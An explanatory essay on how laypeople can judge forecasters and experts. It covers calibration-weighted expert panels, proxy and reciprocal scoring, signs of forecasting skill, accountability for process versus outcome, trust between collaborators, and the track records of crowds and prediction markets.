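Suppose three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each always centres the range on 50. One true answer falls below Eva's range, four fall in its lower half and five in its upper half. Femi's and Gita's misses are evenly divided between too high and too low, and so are their hits. With a cut-off of 0.05, the weights are:

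| Expert | 90% range | True answers outside it | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 30 to 70 | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Femi | 45 to 55 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 32% |
| Gita | 49 to 51 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 3.20 | 0% |

Gita's ranges are the narrowest, but even without the cut-off she would get only 1% of the weight. Someone who always gave a range from 5 to 95 would have an information score of zero, and so would also get no weight.

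The organiser then uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities for each possible value. Averaging the ends of their ranges instead can give absurd results. If one expert is 90% sure that a value is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The real questions in such studies rarely get an answer, so the researchers had to use the test questions to check the weighting method. They set the experts' weights using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split.

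The weighted panels beat panels that gave every expert the same weight in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result that lopsided would happen less than once in five million tries. However, the panels were scored on calibration multiplied by information, which is what the weights are designed to raise. On the held-out questions, the weighted panels were slightly worse calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but they won because their ranges were narrower.

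Weighting experts matters less to someone who wants only a single best estimate. Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the best weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full probabilities with equal weights. Switching from equal to unequal weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%, measured on the same questions that had set the weights.

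Ten questions can be enough here because experts differ so much in calibration and the score falls steeply with each miss, though ten would be far too few to separate two good forecasters by their Brier scores. In the example, two more misses lowered the score from 0.10 to 0.002. The weights of individual experts can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out each possible set of three. Of the eight experts who received some weight, seven had all the weight in some versions and none in others. The method is therefore better supported for combining a panel's judgments than for finding its best member.

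Other researchers have found weaker results, which Colson and Cooke review in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test against weighting, because experts who did badly on that question gain weight when the panel predicts it. In their own test, weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both favourable reviews, so confirmation by researchers with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

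Even a well-tested set of weights helps only if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, call this one of the method's main assumptions. They prefer test questions that ask for predictions in the same field, but these are not always available. In a study of how a parasite affects one species of oyster, no data existed on that combination, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

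Hanea and Nane also advise asking the test questions in exactly the same form as the real ones. They mention two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities were related. A layperson can follow the arithmetic of Cooke's method but has to trust whoever decided that the test questions were similar enough to the real ones. An organiser could favour an expert by choosing questions from that expert's specialty.

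### Scoring against other forecasters

Some forecasts concern events so unusual or distant that nobody can write good test questions. Evaluators can still compare forecasters on the day they answer. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed proxy scores for this purpose in 2017. A proxy score is calculated like a Brier score, but it measures how far a forecast is from the crowd's forecast instead of from the outcome.

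Suppose the crowd's forecast c is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but on average equals the true probability p. If a forecaster says q, and their error is unrelated to the crowd's, the expected proxy score is

(q − p)² + the variance of c.

The variance is the same for everyone, so in the long run the forecasters closest to the truth get the best proxy scores. Proxy scores can also be less noisy than Brier scores. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, its outcome, counted as 1 or 0, is always 50 percentage points from the true probability, while a good crowd's estimate might be only 10 points away.

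Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, summarise the tests of this idea. Witkowski and colleagues compared pairs of forecasters by their proxy scores on 30 questions. The forecaster with the better score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. In a later study, 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. Their proxy scores on about half the events correlated at 0.44 with their accuracy on the other half. The scores were slightly better for identifying poor forecasters than the best ones.

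The method goes wrong when the crowd is biased. Suppose an event has a true probability of 20% and the crowd says 40%. Someone who says 20% gets a proxy score of 0.04, while someone who copies the crowd gets 0, the best possible score. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is also better, are 0.16 and 0.20 respectively. Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that scores of this kind may fail to identify accurate forecasters with unusual views, who may be the people a layperson most needs to find.

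Rewarding people for good proxy scores could make those scores a worse measure of skill. Much of the evidence comes from Good Judgment Project forecasters, who received feedback on their Brier scores, so they were trying to predict events and had no reason to imitate one another. If their pay had depended on agreeing with the crowd, they might have copied it, and closeness to the crowd would have stopped indicating skill.

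One remedy is Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004, in which each person gives an answer and estimates how many people will give each answer. Suppose a group has to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If 60% say yes, but people expected 75% to say yes, then "no" is more popular than expected, so the method picks "no". This is right, because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works when the people who know the answer also know that the mistake is common, so it can't help when nobody knows the answer.

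Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, rewarded forecasters for predicting other forecasters' forecasts. They first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. People scored on predicting other forecasters were as accurate as people scored on predicting the events, and both groups were more accurate than a comparison group with neither incentive. This suggests that the method can motivate people to think carefully about questions that will resolve too late or never, such as what would have happened under a different policy.

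The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If all forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on. But they might also settle on a widely quoted estimate. Forecasters also gain nothing from private knowledge. Someone who has learned that a bridge is about to close would score better by answering as if they didn't know, because the others don't.

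Reciprocal scoring also depends on which group people are rewarded for matching. On the risk of human extinction from AI, for example, matching the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would have required a figure about an eighth as large as matching the experts. The method can show who understands a group's opinion, but a layperson must already have a reason to trust that group. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for very distant risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, but argue that it would be worth using even if it improved knowledge only one to five years ahead.

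### Signs of skill

Some traits are associated with accurate forecasting, and a layperson might notice them before any outcome is known. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared these habits and abilities using data from 515 Good Judgment Project participants who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured the traits on one half where possible, and tested how well the traits predicted accuracy on the other. In the table, a positive correlation means people with more of the trait were more accurate.

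| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Good Brier scores on other questions | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| High scores on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| First forecasts far from an even split | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as open-minded | 0.10 |
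| Describing oneself as a fox, not a hedgehog | 0.08 |
| Having an advanced degree | about 0 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0 |
| Describing oneself as conscientious | −0.13 |

Past accuracy was the best guide, but the figure of 0.74 overstates how well accuracy lasts, because both halves of the questions came from the same period. Forecasters' rankings in one season had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.44 with their rankings in the next. For traders on the project's prediction markets, the correlation for rankings by profit was 0.18 to 0.25, so profits were a less reliable guide than Brier scores.

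The fox result is a reason to be cautious about signs that seem well established. Foxes had done better among Tetlock's political experts, but in the Good Judgment Project the difference was too small to be statistically clear. The personality test may still work for experts. It may also have lost some value once forecasters had read about it and knew which answers would look good. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend observing what people do instead of asking them about themselves. For example, someone looking for open-minded forecasters could check how often each one changes their forecasts.

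Several signs together can be a better guide to competence than any one alone. Atanasov and Himmelstein looked for signs of forecasting skill other than past accuracy. The best forecasters tended to start near the crowd's estimates but give somewhat bolder probabilities, and then make frequent, small changes. Once the analysis included these habits, degrees and political knowledge did not usefully improve its predictions of skill.

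These habits may be signs of effort as much as talent. A person who checks the news every week will make small changes and be right more often, but pointless small changes would not improve anyone's accuracy. The evidence is also mostly about politics and economics, and a patient can't see how often a doctor revised a diagnosis. Reasoning tests explained only about 7% of the differences in accuracy (a correlation of 0.27).

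Written explanations are easier for an outsider to get. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 forecasts with explanations by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They compared the 500 most accurate people with the 500 least accurate. The accurate group wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47 for the inaccurate group. They also quoted outside sources more, used more numbers, expressed more uncertainty and wrote more about the past. The inaccurate group wrote more about the present and future and used more emotional language.

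Given only the text, a computer model correctly identified whether a forecaster was in the top or bottom 500 about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Zong and colleagues widened the groups to the top and bottom 1,000, which included many average forecasters, the model was right about 65% of the time. Two advisers a layperson is choosing between may be even more alike, and so harder to tell apart. But most of the forecasters had made only about ten forecasts with explanations, so luck probably put some of them in the wrong group. The language may therefore be a better guide to lasting skill than the model's success rate suggests.

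A layperson can't rely on these features as rules. Zong and colleagues found that expressions of uncertainty were associated with lower accuracy in financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings, but with higher accuracy on Good Judgment Open. Anyone who knows these features can also add a few numbers and quotations to a careless forecast.

Researchers keep looking for such shortcuts because track records take a long time to build. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, participants in the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to answer enough questions to show their skill.

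### Rewarding good method

Employers can judge how people reach their decisions instead of waiting for results. This also reduces outcome bias by protecting careful decision-makers from blame for bad luck. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people know they will have to justify their method, from outcome accountability, where they know that only the result will count.

Early experiments supported holding people accountable for their method rather than their results. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that people were less likely to put more money into a failing product if they had to justify their method, and more likely if they were answerable for the result. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an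 opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they do not know.

Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) got a different result in a longer experiment, a ten-month tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. People accountable for accuracy forecast better than people accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. One likely reason is that the tournament, unlike the short laboratory experiments, gave them many results to learn from. But people accountable for their method wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for their method alone, and wrote more useful explanations than those accountable for accuracy alone.

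Process accountability may therefore be most useful where results are too rare for anyone to learn much from them, which is also where a layperson most needs it. But people can fake a good process for an audience. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who know their audience's view tend to move towards it, and that people who have already committed to a decision tend to look for ways to defend it. If a manager requires analysts to consider three options, an analyst can choose one and invent the other two afterwards.

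The manager can make this harder by asking for dated notes before the decision and not revealing a preference. But a layperson still cannot judge whether the reasons in the notes are good. They can check simpler things, such as whether an adviser wrote down a probability in advance, considered how often similar projects had failed, and changed the forecast when news arrived. An adviser could do all of this and still misunderstand the subject.

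### Questioning a collaborator

Scientists who work with people from other fields often face this problem. The philosopher Susann Wagenknecht observed and interviewed members of research groups, including an interdisciplinary group of planetary scientists, to find out how they decided whom to rely on.

Wagenknecht distinguishes translucent from opaque dependence. A chemist's dependence is translucent when she hands a routine measurement to another chemist, because she could have done it herself and can judge whether it was done well. Her dependence is opaque when she relies on a geologist for work she could neither do nor properly assess. Many real cases fall between the two, because people who work together for years learn something of each other's fields.

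In *Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust* (2015), Wagenknecht argues that scientists in the second position trust each other only partly, rather than simply taking a colleague's word as Hardwig's account of the physicists might suggest. They check indirectly, by talking through the work repeatedly and asking the colleague to explain it. The chemist may not be able to judge the geologist's method, but she can notice whether he answers her question, whether he can explain the answer in terms she understands, and whether it fits what she knows from her own field.

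Besides their own opinion of a colleague, the scientists relied on things such as the standards of journals and institutions. They also used the order of names on a paper, which shows who did most of the work and who takes responsibility for it.

Questioning a colleague over months is a better test than watching a television debate. A chemist working with a geologist can return to an answer that puzzled her, compare it with what he said earlier, and see whether the samples behaved as he expected. He also has less reason to bluff, because an error in their joint paper would hurt him too. A patient with a ten-minute appointment has few of these advantages, but can still ask what would change the doctor's mind and compare the answer with what another doctor said.

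Wagenknecht's fieldwork shows how careful scientists decide whom to trust, but not how often they trust the right person. A fluent colleague may seem more competent than a better one who explains things badly. To measure how often scientists choose well, researchers would have to record whom they trusted and later find out whose contributions were correct.

### Relying on a crowd

A layperson may not need to find the best expert, because the average of several people's forecasts is usually better than most of the individual ones, as it was among DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters. A crowd also builds a long record much sooner than one person does. If a forecaster is always off by one percentage point on events with a 50% chance, the penalty for that error matches one standard deviation of luck only after 10,000 questions. One forecaster answering 100 questions a year would need a century to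 answer that many, but forecasting platforms have already resolved far more.

The largest such record is the study Tabarrok described, which covered about a million questions on four platforms. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published it in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026. The questions spanned twelve subjects, with horizons from hours to years. Forecasts were well calibrated overall, but in some highly consequential areas the probabilities were regularly too high or too low. An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, reports that forecasts were calibrated even early on, when little information was available.

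The platforms could be well calibrated just by stating base rates, so they also need to be tested against other forecasts. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) compared the Brier scores of prediction markets with those of available alternatives, including a University of Uppsala forecast of deaths in armed conflict. The markets did better, except that they did not consistently beat bookmakers' odds on sport, which also come from betting. This is stronger evidence than calibration that market prices contain useful information, though without a market, people might have used different forecasts from the ones Decker chose.

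A crowd's record belongs to a way of combining opinions, and the people behind it change. They may also be fewer than they seem. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Kalshi's election markets, where 0.2% of traders accounted for 78.7% of the money traded:

| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Profit or loss per dollar traded |
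|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Most of the people in this crowd therefore had little influence on the price, and on average they lost money. The price was no less accurate for this, because the heaviest traders were also the most successful. But anyone relying on a market is trusting that enough informed people still find trading worth their time. If those few heavy traders left or moved to other subjects, the market's past accuracy would be a poorer guide to its next forecast.

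Some traders in a prediction market may have inside information that will not help them with other questions. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that the researchers who found a small group of skilled accounts on Polymarket also identified 1,950 that may have traded on non-public information. An official who bets on next week's announcement makes the market price more accurate. But nobody has inside knowledge of an event thirty years away, so accuracy that came from leaks gives a layperson no reason to trust the market's forecast of it.
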